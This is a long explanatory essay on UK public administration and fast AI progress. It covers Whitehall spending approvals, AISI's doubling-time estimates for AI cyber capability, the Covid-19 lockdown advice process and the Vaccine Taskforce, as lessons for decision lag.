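# How governments organise advice and decisions when AI moves faster than their institutions

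## How Whitehall normally takes a decision, and why fast AI progress strains it

In the United Kingdom, ministers take most central government decisions on advice from permanent civil servants. These officials work in departments, each with its own budget and minister. The departments are collectively called Whitehall, after the London street where several are based. A proposal usually starts with a fairly junior official and passes a series of checks inside the department. If it is expensive or novel, it then faces more checks at the Treasury, the finance ministry. Most of the people who write and check the advice are generalists, who move between subjects over their careers.

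Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is hard for this machinery to handle because the models change within months, specialists struggle to forecast them, and most of those specialists work for the companies that build them. Some governments have left AI to ordinary departments. Others have built small units that answer directly to the head of government, or have exempted such units from the standard rules on money and hiring. The European Union has written a role for expert warning into law. Judging any of these arrangements requires knowing what the ordinary process consists of and what it prevents.

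### One purchase, from official to minister

Suppose officials in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) want to spend £50 million on computing power. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the part of the department that tests frontier AI, would use it to run larger tests.

The proposal starts as a submission, the written advice on which a minister decides. It sets out the problem, the options, the costs and legal risks, and a recommendation. A policy official drafts it, lawyers, economists and finance staff comment, and a senior official signs it off. This review protects the minister from relying on one enthusiastic official's view, and it leaves a record of who advised what. Submissions have no common form. The Cabinet Office's *Parliamentary Written Question* (2024), a reply to the Green MP Ellie Chowns, confirms that each department is responsible for its own template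 and guidance. The reply also gives an example of how templates grow, since departments had received advice to amend theirs to reflect a legal duty on environmental principles.

A minister's agreement to the submission does not release any money. The department also needs a business case, which has three stages in the classic model of HM Treasury's *Treasury Approvals Process for projects and programmes* (2026). In the strategic outline case, the department argues that something needs doing and cuts a long list of options to a short one, which might be to buy machines, rent them from a cloud company, share a university's or do nothing. In the outline business case, it examines the shortlist in detail and picks a preferred option. The full business case follows the procurement, when the department knows the supplier and the price. Simple projects inside an established programme may merge the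 first two stages, but significant or standalone projects may not. The stages guard against buying the first option considered and against discovering the real cost after signing. They also generate a lot of paperwork. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* lists "overly long and complicated guidance" among the problems with the Green Book, the government's manual for appraising spending, and promises to shorten it radically.

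The department's accounting officer, usually its permanent secretary, must also test the proposal against four standards. HM Treasury's *Novel, Contentious or Repercussive Spending* (2026), a letter to accounting officers that carries revised rules, defines them:

- Regularity: the spending has a legal basis, fits the budgets that Parliament voted and has Treasury authority.
- Propriety: it meets high standards of public conduct and respects what Parliament expects.
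- Value for money: it achieves the minister's aim in a way that is good value for the public purse as a whole, compared with the alternatives and with doing nothing, and allowing for different degrees of success or failure.
- Feasibility: the department can carry it out accurately, sustainably and on time with the resources it has.

If a minister's wish conflicts with any one of these, the accounting officer must ask for written instructions, known as a ministerial direction, before going ahead. Responsibility for the spending then passes to the minister. The check has force because accounting officers answer personally to Parliament for the money. The UK government's *Public spending the accountability framework* describes how they appear as witnesses at public hearings of the Committee of Public Accounts, the House of Commons committee that examines value for money.

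Whether the Treasury must approve the £50 million depends partly on size. Each department can spend up to set limits on its own authority, and these apply to a project's whole-life cost, including VAT. But the Treasury must approve any spending that is novel, contentious or "repercussive" (likely to set a precedent or to push up costs elsewhere in the public sector), however small the sum. This rule could apply even to a department that has bought computing power before, because the Treasury regards a significant change in the scale or scope of an existing activity as likely to be novel. A Treasury spending team does a desk-based review of most proposals, but the Treasury recommends that a panel chaired by a director or deputy director review novel ones. A department may make a formal submission only after it has finished its own checks and consulted the government's central specialists in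 fields such as digital and commercial work. The Treasury aims to respond within 28 calendar days, but the department cannot treat a lack of response as approval. These controls stop one department from committing money that nobody has budgeted, or from setting a precedent that affects every other department.

Testing AI models affects other ministers' responsibilities, so the policy behind the purchase may also need collective agreement. Every affected minister clears it, in a Cabinet committee or through an exchange of letters called a write-round, so that one department cannot commit the whole government to something another would have opposed. Ministers will not agree a policy with spending implications unless Treasury ministers are content, but under HM Treasury rules their consent in a write-round is not spending approval, and the business case still has to go through separately. How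 long write-rounds take is not public knowledge. In *Prime Minister*, a minister, Gould (2025), answered a parliamentary question about the average number of days by citing the privacy of ministerial discussions. Thomas-Symonds (2026) reported in *Collective Responsibility* that officials were still analysing options for reforming the procedure.

Then the department has to buy the machines. Public procurement law normally requires a competition, which protects against favouritism and inflated prices. The Procurement Act 2023 adds a standstill of eight working days between the award notice and the contract, so that a losing bidder can object. The department has little room to save time by starting the competition while the Treasury is still considering the business case. Naming a preferred bidder early, or going to market with a proposed contract value, can require Treasury consent, because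 either step makes it harder for the Treasury to refuse.

It also has to find people to run the machines. Civil servants win their posts on merit, through fair and open competition, which keeps ministers from appointing their friends. Pay scales keep departments from outbidding one another. If DSIT wants to offer a machine-learning engineer unusual terms, it may need Treasury approval, because HM Treasury always treats changes to employment terms as novel, contentious or repercussive if they would set a precedent for similar central government jobs.

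Three Treasury rounds at 28 days each take 84 days. Drafting, internal checks, the write-round, the competition and the hiring add more time, though some of these steps overlap. A year is a reasonable working assumption for a purchase like this one, but it is not a measured average. This is the process as it stands after recent cuts. In April 2026 Darren Jones, the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, told the Commons that a scheme named Project Reset had just gone live, "slashing the number of central approval processes" (Hansard, *Cross-departmental Working*, 2026).

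### Speed and decision lag

Decision lag is the time between a change in the world and the government decision that responds to it. The harm it does depends on how fast the world is changing. If a capability doubles every d months and the decision lag is L months, then by the time the government decides, the capability has grown to 2^(L/d) times the level described in the advice. It has doubled if the lag is d months and quadrupled if the lag is 2d months.

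The value of d has to be measured, usually using the "time horizon". METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, defines this in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model should succeed with a given probability. The horizon measures a task's difficulty rather than the model's working time, since models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they can do.

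AISI applies the same idea to hacking. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks frontier models complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). Its November 2025 estimate was 8 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks. The table gives the growth factor for each doubling time.

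| Decision lag L | d = 8 months | d = 4.7 months | d = 4.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 days (three Treasury rounds) | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 12 months | 2.8 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| 18 months | 4.8 | 14.2 | 19.5 |

If the length of task that frontier models can manage doubles every 4.7 months and the lag is one year, the models the department ends up testing can manage tasks nearly six times as long as those the official had in mind when drafting the submission. In AISI's set-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, succeeded 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. A one-year lag allows about two and a half doublings, which would turn 16 minutes into about an hour and a half. To keep growth during the lag below a doubling, the lag has to be shorter than 4.7 months, and the three Treasury rounds alone would take more than half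 of that time.

The sixfold growth is in the length of tasks. The damage a hacker could do and the computing power that testers need have not necessarily grown by the same factor. AISI's tasks are self-contained puzzles, and AISI cautions that its evidence does not show how these capabilities would fare against defended, real-world systems. It timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more. METR's tasks, unlike most office work, have clear success criteria that let software score them. METR regards its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

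METR's newer tests also point to a gap between checkable work and other work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November 2026, reports results on longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations that the models designed to be useful. The middle column of the table is therefore a fair guide only to tasks with a checkable answer, such as breaking into a test system. Even for those tasks its figures may be too low, because two models released after February 2026 beat AISI's trend by a wide margin. Nobody has a comparable doubling time for work that depends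 on judgement.

Fast AI progress strains the business case most. Each stage builds on an estimate of need that officials made at an earlier one, and for AI testing that estimate keeps changing. AISI caps its time-horizon tests at 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per task so that results stay comparable over the years. In its simulated attacks on corporate networks it allows up to 100 million, forty times as many, and finds that performance would probably still improve beyond that. An outline case that budgeted for the smaller figure would fall far short. Correcting the figure can lengthen the delay that made the correction necessary. HM Treasury will consider leaving the final approval to the department only if the project's scope, schedule, costs and benefits have not materially changed since the outline stage, and a substantial later change counts as a "reset",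 which normally sends a revised case back for approval.

Whitehall can sometimes move faster than this. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it held back from the public because of its hacking ability. AISI released its own test findings six days later, as The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* recounts. By the middle of the month the government had sent business leaders an open letter, which techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) summarises. But both responses drew on staff and machines already in place, and neither needed a new purchase on the scale of the imaginary one. The letter recommended the same precautions as for conventional cyber threats.

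### Unpredictability, private knowledge and departmental boundaries

Fast AI progress is hard for departments to plan for because its pace is unpredictable. A department that knew capability would grow sixfold in a year could write a business case on that basis, but AISI's own estimate changed within months. An official who planned in November 2025 with a doubling time of 8 months would have expected capability to grow 2.8 times over the next year. Three months later, the best estimate implied growth of 5.9 times. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had called the 8-month figure an upper bound on the doubling time. But the two newer models then exceeded the revised trend as well, and AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Capability can jump even without a new product, as it did when a later version of Mythos completed a simulated attack that no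 model had managed before.

Fast AI progress strains the accounting officer's test more than any other step. Judging value for money means comparing a proposal with doing nothing, allowing for the chances of success and failure, and nobody can put firm numbers on those chances for AI. The astronomer Lord Rees told the commission behind the Institute for Government's *Power with purpose*, a 2024 study of No 10, the Cabinet Office and the Treasury: "You can't predict the rate of progress and we have to accept that." The accounting officer must still either sign or ask for a direction.

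Private companies hold most of the knowledge that would narrow the uncertainty, a problem Tony Blair and William Hague stressed in a 2023 report. Even outsiders with unusual access cannot pass on everything they learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The New York Times reports that AISI's researchers receive no information about how companies train the leading models.

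The usual commenters on a submission can therefore check the law and the arithmetic but not the central technical claim. The department can ask the companies, which have an interest in the answer, or hire people who used to work for them. Pay rules make hiring them difficult. Below its senior leadership, AISI pays up to £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service, but The New York Times found that many of its staff had given up pay packages worth millions at AI companies. The government can still recruit, but it depends on people willing to take a very large pay cut out of interest or a sense of duty.

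The fourth pressure is that AI cuts across departmental boundaries. One general-purpose model can affect computer security, biology, chemistry and political persuasion. AISI tests for all of them, but different ministers are responsible for them. Even the open letter of April 2026 drew on DSIT, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. DSIT would pay for the £50 million purchase, while much of the benefit would go to security agencies and other departments. Under Treasury rules, a lead department should answer for the business case in such projects and involve the others before each approval point. But the Treasury negotiates funding with each department separately, and the Institute for Government concluded that this reinforces silos and makes cross-cutting problems harder to tackle. Collective agreement is meant to fix this, but the more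 departments a model affects, the more ministers have to clear the response.

### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

Worries about speed and ignorance predate AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic account, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can still steer it easily, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say which way. By the time the effects are plain, firms, habits and investments have grown up around it, and steering has become slow and expensive.

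Legal scholars call a related difficulty the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than the law that governs it. Gary Marchant, an American law professor who helped to popularise the term in a 2011 book, saw two causes. Much law assumes that the technology it covers will stay the same, and legislatures, regulators and courts have become slower at revising the law. British spending rules create a small version of the same problem. A department usually needs an Act of Parliament before it spends money on delivering a significant new policy that ministers intend to last. With Treasury consent, it can go ahead without one if the initiative lasts no more than two years or costs no more than £2.75 million a year. A permanent testing scheme with new functions might therefore have to wait for a bill, although a pilot could start under these exceptions.

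The two ideas conflict in practice. If the problem is pace, the remedy is to decide faster, but that also means deciding earlier, when, as Collingridge argued, governments know less. Halving the lag on the £50 million purchase from twelve months to six would cut the growth factor from 5.9 to 2.4, but the government would commit the money with six months' less evidence about what testers need.

Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. For the imaginary purchase, this would favour renting computing power for a year over building a data centre, even at a higher price per hour. The value-for-money test allows for different degrees of success or failure, so it can accommodate this choice, but only if the business case includes the value of being able to change course.

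### What the slow steps catch

Some months of delay are not a loss, although the growth factor counts every month as one. The Treasury already permits a faster route for urgent spending, in which a department agrees a plan in advance and runs some steps in parallel. It warns that accelerated projects can carry heightened risks, particularly of fraud and error, and advises departments to keep up strong internal challenge and to set aside money from the start for "clean-up costs", meaning recovery and enforcement afterwards.

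AI purchases probably need that challenge more than most. The buyer knows less about the product than the seller, the need is hard to estimate, and there are few earlier purchases to compare with. An economist's question about demand, or a losing bidder's complaint, is most useful in these conditions. Waiting can also bring new information. A department that fixed its requirements in November 2025 would have based them on a growth estimate that AISI replaced within three months.

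The harm done by the lag therefore depends largely on how much of it is spent checking rather than queueing. A 28-day delay may be worthwhile if a Treasury panel uses it to test a cost estimate. If the paper just sits in an inbox for those 28 days, nobody catches any errors, and the models' task length grows by about 15% at a doubling time of 4.7 months. Ministers plainly believe that much of the delay is useless, and the Cabinet Office's *Ministers rip up consultation culture* (2026) calls it "sludge". They have not published the figures that people outside government would need to check this, at least for write-rounds.

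## Scientific advice and the first Covid-19 lockdown, 2020

The early months of Covid-19 are the best-documented recent case of British ministers taking expert advice about something that grew exponentially. Prime minister Boris Johnson announced the first national lockdown on 23 March 2020, two months after the government's scientific advisers began meeting about the virus. A public inquiry led by the former judge Baroness Hallett later questioned the ministers, officials and scientists involved. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025) presents the inquiry's findings on how the UK's four governments made the central decisions.

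### How advice reached the prime minister

In an emergency, the government calls together the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which has no standing members. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Sir Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, chaired its Covid-19 meetings and drew up the first invitations with its secretariat. According to Hallett, Vallance ranked with the permanent secretaries and reported to the Cabinet Secretary, the UK's most senior civil servant. Whitty was the government's principal medical adviser and served health ministers as well as the prime minister.

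Most of the modelling came from SPI-M-O, a SAGE subgroup of specialists in how infections spread. Teams from Imperial College London, the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine and other universities ran separate models, challenged one another's results and sent them to SAGE. The secretariat wrote minutes that presented SAGE's discussion as a consensus, and circulated them across government. Vallance and Whitty also briefed Johnson in person.

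COBR, the committee of ministers and senior officials that coordinates the response to major crises, made most of the formal decisions in early 2020. Its secretariat, a Cabinet Office team, sent most of the questions SAGE received. Advice could reach COBR this way in days, without the Treasury rounds and write-rounds that an ordinary spending proposal goes through.

### From the first alert to the lockdown

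- **2 January 2020:** An alert service for health workers carried a notice about a mystery viral illness in China, as BBC News' *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* recounts.
- **22 January:** SAGE held its first meeting on the virus. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, chaired COBR's meetings in January and February, because his department led on pandemics.
- **3 February:** SPI-M-O produced a statement on how possible interventions might delay a British outbreak, which appears among the documents released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry.
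- **Early March:** Johnson began to chair COBR. The Inquiry concluded that he should have done so by 18 February.
- **10 March:** Neil Ferguson, an Imperial College modeller, emailed a paper on the timing of interventions to Ben Warner, an adviser in No 10. He was extremely keen for Johnson to see it, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 22 November 2023* (2023).
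- **13 March:** By this date it was clear that there were several times more cases than advisers had estimated, and that merely slowing the spread could leave hospitals overwhelmed.
- **16 March:** The government advised people to isolate if ill, to quarantine with their households and to keep their distance from others. These measures were voluntary.
- **18 March:** Whitty sent Johnson and Hancock a paper warning that London could run out of intensive care beds in 15 days.
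- **23 March:** Johnson ordered the lockdown in a televised address.

### A doubling time of five days or three

Whitty based his paper of 18 March, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) quotes, on how quickly Covid-19 patients would fill London's intensive care beds. The city had 800 such beds, and Covid-19 patients occupied just over 100 of them. Whitty assumed that their number doubled every five to six days. Three doublings would fill all the beds, in as little as 15 days.

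The true doubling time was probably about three days. Modellers at Imperial College and statisticians at Oxford later estimated that infections rose from 200,000 on 14 March to 1.5 million on 23 March, which implies a doubling every 3.1 days. The Canary, a left-wing news site, relayed these figures from a Sunday Times investigation. Advisers appear to have recognised the faster spread late. *UK Covid-19 Inquiry*, a 2023 blog post about the modelling evidence, argues from SAGE's minutes that the correction to three days came only on 23 March, the day of the lockdown.

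The table shows the difference this makes, starting from 1,000 cases and from 100 occupied beds on 18 March.

| Doubling time | Cases after two weeks | Date London's 800 beds fill |
|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 5,000 | 5 April |
| 5 days | 7,000 | 2 April |
| 3 days | 25,400 | 27 March |

Changing the estimated doubling time from five days to three multiplies the cases expected after two weeks by more than three and a half, and it changes which policies make sense. Whitty's paper included SAGE's advice that it would take two to three weeks to understand the effect of the measures of 16 March. If cases doubled every five days, the first evidence might just arrive before the beds ran out, but if they doubled every three days, the beds would be full several days before anyone knew whether the measures had worked.

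These dates assume, as Whitty's paper did, that the measures already in place had no effect and that every bed was available for Covid-19 patients. Whitty called the picture "uncertain and moving", but the figure that proved most accurate was outside his paper's range of five to six days.

### What the Inquiry found

Hallett described the response of all four governments as "too little, too late". In *Module 2 Report*, her statement on publication, she called February 2020 "a lost month". By then scientists knew that China had far more serious cases than it was reporting and that the virus had spread beyond its borders. All four governments also knew that in a reasonable worst case up to 80% of the population would catch it. Yet they did not plan for a possible lockdown or fix a test and trace system that was clearly inadequate for a pandemic. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In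 Brief’ summary* attributes part of this complacency to misleading assurances from the Department of Health and Social Care.

Hallett found that by 23 March ministers had no choice but to impose a lockdown, because of their own earlier failures. If they had introduced the measures of 16 March sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter, or conceivably unnecessary.

The Government Office for Science, which provides SAGE's secretariat, had argued that SAGE was fit for purpose and needed refinement but no fundamental change (GO-Science, 2024). In the Inquiry, Hallett broadly agreed, and most of her criticisms concerned how the rest of government used SAGE.

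Officials often asked SAGE and its subgroups questions that were too vague to answer or more detailed than the data could support. Departments also bypassed the proper channel and sent requests straight to subgroups, sometimes with what one chair called "almost impossible timescales". Above all, the scientists did not know what the government was trying to achieve. John Edmunds, a modeller at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, told the Inquiry that SPI-M-O was slow to model lockdowns in detail and spent too little time on them in early March, because it was not clear to him that such radical measures were politically acceptable. openDemocracy's *Government’s pandemic modellers ‘weren’t given key policy information’* reports similar evidence from Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O.

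Scientists did not get information back from ministers either. Vallance and Whitty took care not to repeat ministers' private discussions to SAGE. This protected the science from political pressure, but it left participants unsure which of their papers had mattered. One said that advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole".

The Inquiry also found faults in how SAGE presented its advice. The minutes left out minority opinions and only occasionally stated how confident the group was. Many ministers lacked the confidence to question technical material, and they often mistook scenarios of what would happen under given assumptions for forecasts. Ministers used some version of the phrase "following the science" at half of the 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April. Hallett thought the phrase obscured the fact that ministers made the decisions. Nobody outside government could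 check the claim until 29 May, when the government published SAGE's minutes.

Hallett found that the centre of government had a "toxic and chaotic culture" and that the prime minister largely bypassed his Cabinet. *Covid Inquiry* (Markson, 2025) reports her finding that this culture lowered the quality of advice and made it hard for No 10 and the Cabinet Office to recruit senior leaders. She was equally critical of the rule that one department leads on each type of emergency, which left the health department in charge of a crisis that affected schools, borders, policing and the economy. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry called this arrangement "fatally flawed" for a pandemic and concluded that the Cabinet Office should have taken over earlier.

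### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

The Inquiry's most quoted estimate is that a lockdown a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020, a reduction of 48%. The percentage came from Ferguson's evidence and from a paper by Knock and colleagues, who fitted a model to the course of the real epidemic and then reran it with earlier restrictions. The Inquiry calculated the 23,000 itself by subtracting the modelled deaths from the actual deaths.

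The figure covers only the first wave. BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* notes that the Inquiry did not claim that the death toll of the whole pandemic would have been lower. People who avoided infection in the spring could still catch the virus in the autumn.

The sharpest criticism came from the statistics regulator. In a letter to the Inquiry, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report of the UK Covid-19*, Ed Humpherson of the Office for Statistics Regulation objected to the executive summary's statement that modelling had "established" the reduction. No model can establish what would have happened. He had also learned from Ferguson that the model moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. The 23,000 is therefore an estimate of the deaths that would have been avoided by introducing all the measures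 a week earlier. It does not isolate the deaths caused by relying on voluntary measures from 16 to 23 March, though most readers would have understood it that way.

In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report of the UK Covid-19*, the Inquiry's secretary, Connah (2026), accepted that the word "established" was too definitive. He noted that the main report used more careful language and that the academic paper had not clearly stated its assumption about the voluntary measures. He stood by the finding that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, because it rested on all the evidence, not on one model.

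A rough check suggests that the model's estimate of 48% is not too high. Infections grow 2.6-fold in a week if they double every five days, and fivefold if they double every three. If nothing else had changed, acting a week earlier would have cut the first wave by 62% in the slower case and 80% in the faster one. But the wide spread in these figures shows how much the answer depends on assumptions, particularly about how people would have behaved.

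Other critics went further. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accuse the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact, in an analysis reported in GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. Heneghan was not a neutral observer, since he had taken part in a meeting Johnson held with dissenting scientists in September 2020. But his complaint about certainty is close to the regulator's, and the Inquiry has largely conceded it.

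A writer for UnHerd (2025) objects that Hallett never weighed the costs of lockdown, and cites economists who believe that they far exceeded the benefits. Counting the deaths avoided cannot settle whether they did. Ministers had little economic analysis to go on at the time, because economics had no equivalent of SAGE and the Treasury did not think it could meaningfully model the overall cost of a lockdown. Hallett argues that acting earlier might have avoided the lockdown and therefore its costs. An Inquiry witness, in an article carried by allAfrica, agrees that avoiding lockdown should have been the aim but heard surprisingly little evidence about how to do it. Most witnesses argued only about how much sooner the lockdown should have come. The majority favoured one week, though Hancock favoured three.

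### Data, consensus or ministers

The delay could have come from poor data, from advice reduced to a single consensus, or from ministers who did not act on what they heard. The evidence for poor data is strongest for the first half of March, when tests were few, surveillance was weak and nobody knew how far the virus had spread. According to the BBC's health editor, Pym, the Inquiry found that containment had failed by 12 March, but that SAGE's experts had not advised a change because they did not know the extent of the spread. Even on 18 March, the prime minister was reading a paper that overestimated the doubling time.

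The caution came partly from bad data and partly from a judgement about policy. Whitty did not want the UK to be the first country to abandon containment, and preferred to wait until the World Health Organization accepted that there was a pandemic. Better figures might have changed his mind. The Inquiry called his approach wrong.

The case against consensus is weaker. Medley estimated that reaching agreement added "at most two calendar days". Infections that double every three days grow by almost 60% in that time, but the delay is still small beside a lost month. The more serious worry is that agreement hid useful dissent. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh who sat on SPI-M-O, argued that a single view gives policymakers too few options and steers them towards one course of action. This could explain the delay only if some of the scientists had pressed for a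 much earlier lockdown without ministers hearing of it. The closest example is Ferguson's email of 10 March, but he sent it to an adviser in No 10. Vallance and Whitty also tried to convey the range of opinion when they briefed Johnson, and officials from several departments came to watch SAGE's debates as the crisis grew. The Inquiry concluded that the consensus approach had, on balance, worked. Edmunds's evidence suggests instead that lockdown received so little attention because nobody had told the modellers it was a serious option.

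Ministers' failure to act explains the delay in February much better than the delay in the final week before lockdown. In February the worst case had been set out in writing and the weakness of testing was known, but the governments did not respond with any urgency. Officials share the blame, because the health department had assured the governments that the country was well prepared. Hallett found that by mid-March the governments had "clear and compelling advice", and Johnson still took until 23 March to order a lockdown. But the paper he received on 18 March also stated that SAGE needed two to three weeks to judge the measures he had just announced.

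Vallance wrote in his private notes that Johnson "just couldn't get it", referring to doubling times. He wrote this on 22 July, four months after the lockdown began. It is good evidence that Johnson found the idea difficult, but weak evidence about why the decision was delayed in March.

Poor data best explains the hesitation in mid-March, and consensus probably mattered least. The data was still so poor partly because of the inaction in February, since the government could have expanded testing and surveillance once it had been warned.

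### How far the comparison with AI goes

Delay can be measured in doublings for AI much as it can for an epidemic. The estimated doubling time of the epidemic fell from between five and six days to about three, and AISI's estimated doubling time for hacking tasks fell by a similar proportion. At the three-day rate, the epidemic could double 2.3 times in the week between the voluntary measures and the lockdown. At AISI's revised rate of one doubling every 4.7 months, 2.3 doublings take 11 months, slightly less than the year that an ordinary purchase of computing power might take.

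But an epidemic follows a known kind of curve. Infections grow exponentially while most people can still catch the virus, then slow as people become immune or avoid one another. Epidemiologists understood this long before 2020, but they lacked the values to put into their models, such as how many people each case infects and what share of infected people die. Each infection also counts the same, so if infections double, hospital admissions and deaths should roughly double some weeks later, unless treatment or the mix of patients changes.

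AI progress has no agreed unit of this kind. The time horizon is the nearest candidate, but nobody has shown that doubling it doubles the harm a model could do. No established theory predicts when growth will slow. A minister could reasonably ask Whitty how many beds London would need in two weeks, but could not ask an AI adviser a comparable question until experts agreed on what to count.

AI progress also takes much longer to measure than an epidemic. Hospitals can count admissions and deaths every day, so a government with working surveillance soon learns if its estimate is wrong. Over two weeks, cases that double every five days rise sevenfold and cases that double every three days rise 25-fold, a difference large enough to see even in poor data. New evidence about AI arrives when a company releases a model, or gives testers early access, and someone has run the tests. AISI could not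 have learned from another two weeks of counting whether the two models that beat its revised trend were a one-off jump.

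## The Vaccine Taskforce and the emergency buying of protective equipment, 2020

On 24 March 2020, the day after Johnson ordered the lockdown, Vallance sent a WhatsApp message to Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, saying he wanted to set up a vaccine taskforce because "It can't all just sit in DHSC", the Department of Health and Social Care. Cummings agreed. *Witness Statement of Alexandra Jones* (Jones, 2025) quotes the exchange. Jones, then director of science at the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS), began work on the taskforce the next day, after the Cabinet Secretary agreed that BEIS should lead it.

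Ministers later treated the Vaccine Taskforce as a model for other units, including ones for AI. In the same months, officials also set aside normal procurement to buy personal protective equipment (PPE) such as masks, gowns and gloves, and nearly two-thirds of the money went to waste. Both operations were exempt from normal processes, so the exemption alone cannot explain why the Taskforce went well.

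### A line to the prime minister, and money from a department

Vallance argued that because nobody had a vaccine to sell yet, the government would have to support research, trials and factories while it negotiated for doses. The health department was overloaded, and BEIS already worked closely with drug companies. Vallance knew the industry, having run research at GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), one of the world's largest vaccine makers. The taskforce owed its existence partly to luck. Jones points out that setting up operational teams is not normally part of a chief scientific adviser's job, and that a future adviser may have no medical background.

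It launched on 17 April with a small team of BEIS officials and a board of outside advisers. One of the advisers was Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who had invested in biotechnology for about 30 years. Bingham (2025), in *First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham*, recalls that the officials knew little about the drug industry and had hired a management consultancy with no vaccine expertise to survey the candidates. On 5 May, Hancock asked her on Johnson's behalf to become full-time chair. She accepted the next day, on these conditions:

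- a clear mandate and a direct reporting line to the prime minister
- a base in BEIS, with rapid decisions
- a dedicated budget agreed across government
- a term of six months
- the right to approve all communications in advance.

The Cabinet Secretary's letter of appointment, dated 15 May, largely reflected these terms. The post was unpaid.

According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020), the chair set the strategy and was not accountable to BEIS or the health department. But her reporting line did not give her control of public money. A senior official was responsible for the taskforce's performance and reported to BEIS's accounting officer, and the business secretary, Alok Sharma, answered to Parliament for the spending. The government did not settle the details of the official's responsibilities until November 2020, by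 which time it had signed at least four vaccine contracts.

Bingham had little contact with Johnson beyond occasional text messages, though she spoke to Sharma most weekends. Her line to Johnson seems to have mattered mainly because other people in Whitehall knew she had it. Her deputy, Clive Dix, took over in December 2020 and, as far as she knows, never received a letter of engagement. She says he got less cooperation than she had and resigned as a result. This is only her account, and the pressure to cooperate may have eased anyway, since vaccines were already in use. Even when Bingham had her line to Johnson in 2020, the Cabinet Office demanded progress spreadsheets twice a week and blocked advertising that the taskforce's approved budget already covered.

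Bingham recruited the industry specialists, and Nick Elliott, a director general with a military background, assembled the officials. Dix's team of outsiders assessed the vaccines, and other specialists dealt with factories and clinical trials. Officials negotiated the contracts, wrote the business cases and managed the programme. By December 2020, the taskforce had the equivalent of about 202 full-time staff, 40% of them from outside the civil service.

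### Approving purchases that would probably fail

In April 2020, vaccine experts told Bingham that a candidate in clinical trials had about a 15% chance of working, and that one not yet in trials had a chance of 10% or lower. A department that judged each candidate separately at these odds might have bought nothing.

The chance of success is much higher with several vaccines than with one. If each of n vaccines has an independent chance p of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 15% each, that is 68% for seven vaccines and 86% for twelve, the number BEIS first planned to buy. The true figures were probably lower, because the chances were not independent. Most of the leading candidates trained the immune system to recognise the virus's spike protein, so a mistake about the spike could have made them all fail. The taskforce therefore bought four types of vaccine,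 including one made from the whole virus. In June, BEIS estimated a 26% to 77% chance of developing a successful vaccine, delivering it on schedule and getting it to the public.

BEIS also wrote a single business case for the whole programme, which asked the Treasury for up to £5.2 billion and so gave the taskforce a ring-fenced budget. It estimated the benefits at between £11 billion and £231 billion. If those figures assumed success, a 26% chance of a £20 billion benefit would have been enough to cover the cost. The expected benefit would therefore have fallen short only if the chance of success and the size of the benefit were both near the bottom of their estimated ranges. The financial risk was smaller still, because the government would owe much of the money only if a vaccine won approval.

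Bingham considered these calculations guesswork and the Treasury's method unfit for the purpose. The standard template had no place for a scientific case, although the science largely determined whether a purchase was worth making. *Learnings from the vaccines taskforce* (Carroll, Nguyen Van Tam and colleagues, 2024), an account by senior members of the taskforce and other researchers, adds that the Treasury's Green Book treats risk as harm to avoid, whereas the taskforce took risks deliberately to learn. These are fair criticisms of the form, but the Treasury did approve the business case, though it took from June to September. Bingham thought this too slow but concedes that it did not delay the work, because the taskforce could negotiate in the meantime and needed formal consent only for binding contracts.

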